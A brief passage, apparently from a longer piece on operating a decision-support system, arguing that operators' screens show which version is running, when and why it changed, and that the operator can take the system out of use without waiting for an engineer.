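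Returning to the old version changes the advice again, possibly mid-shift. The operator's screen should show which version is running, when it last changed and why, and she should have the authority to take it out of use without waiting for an engineer.
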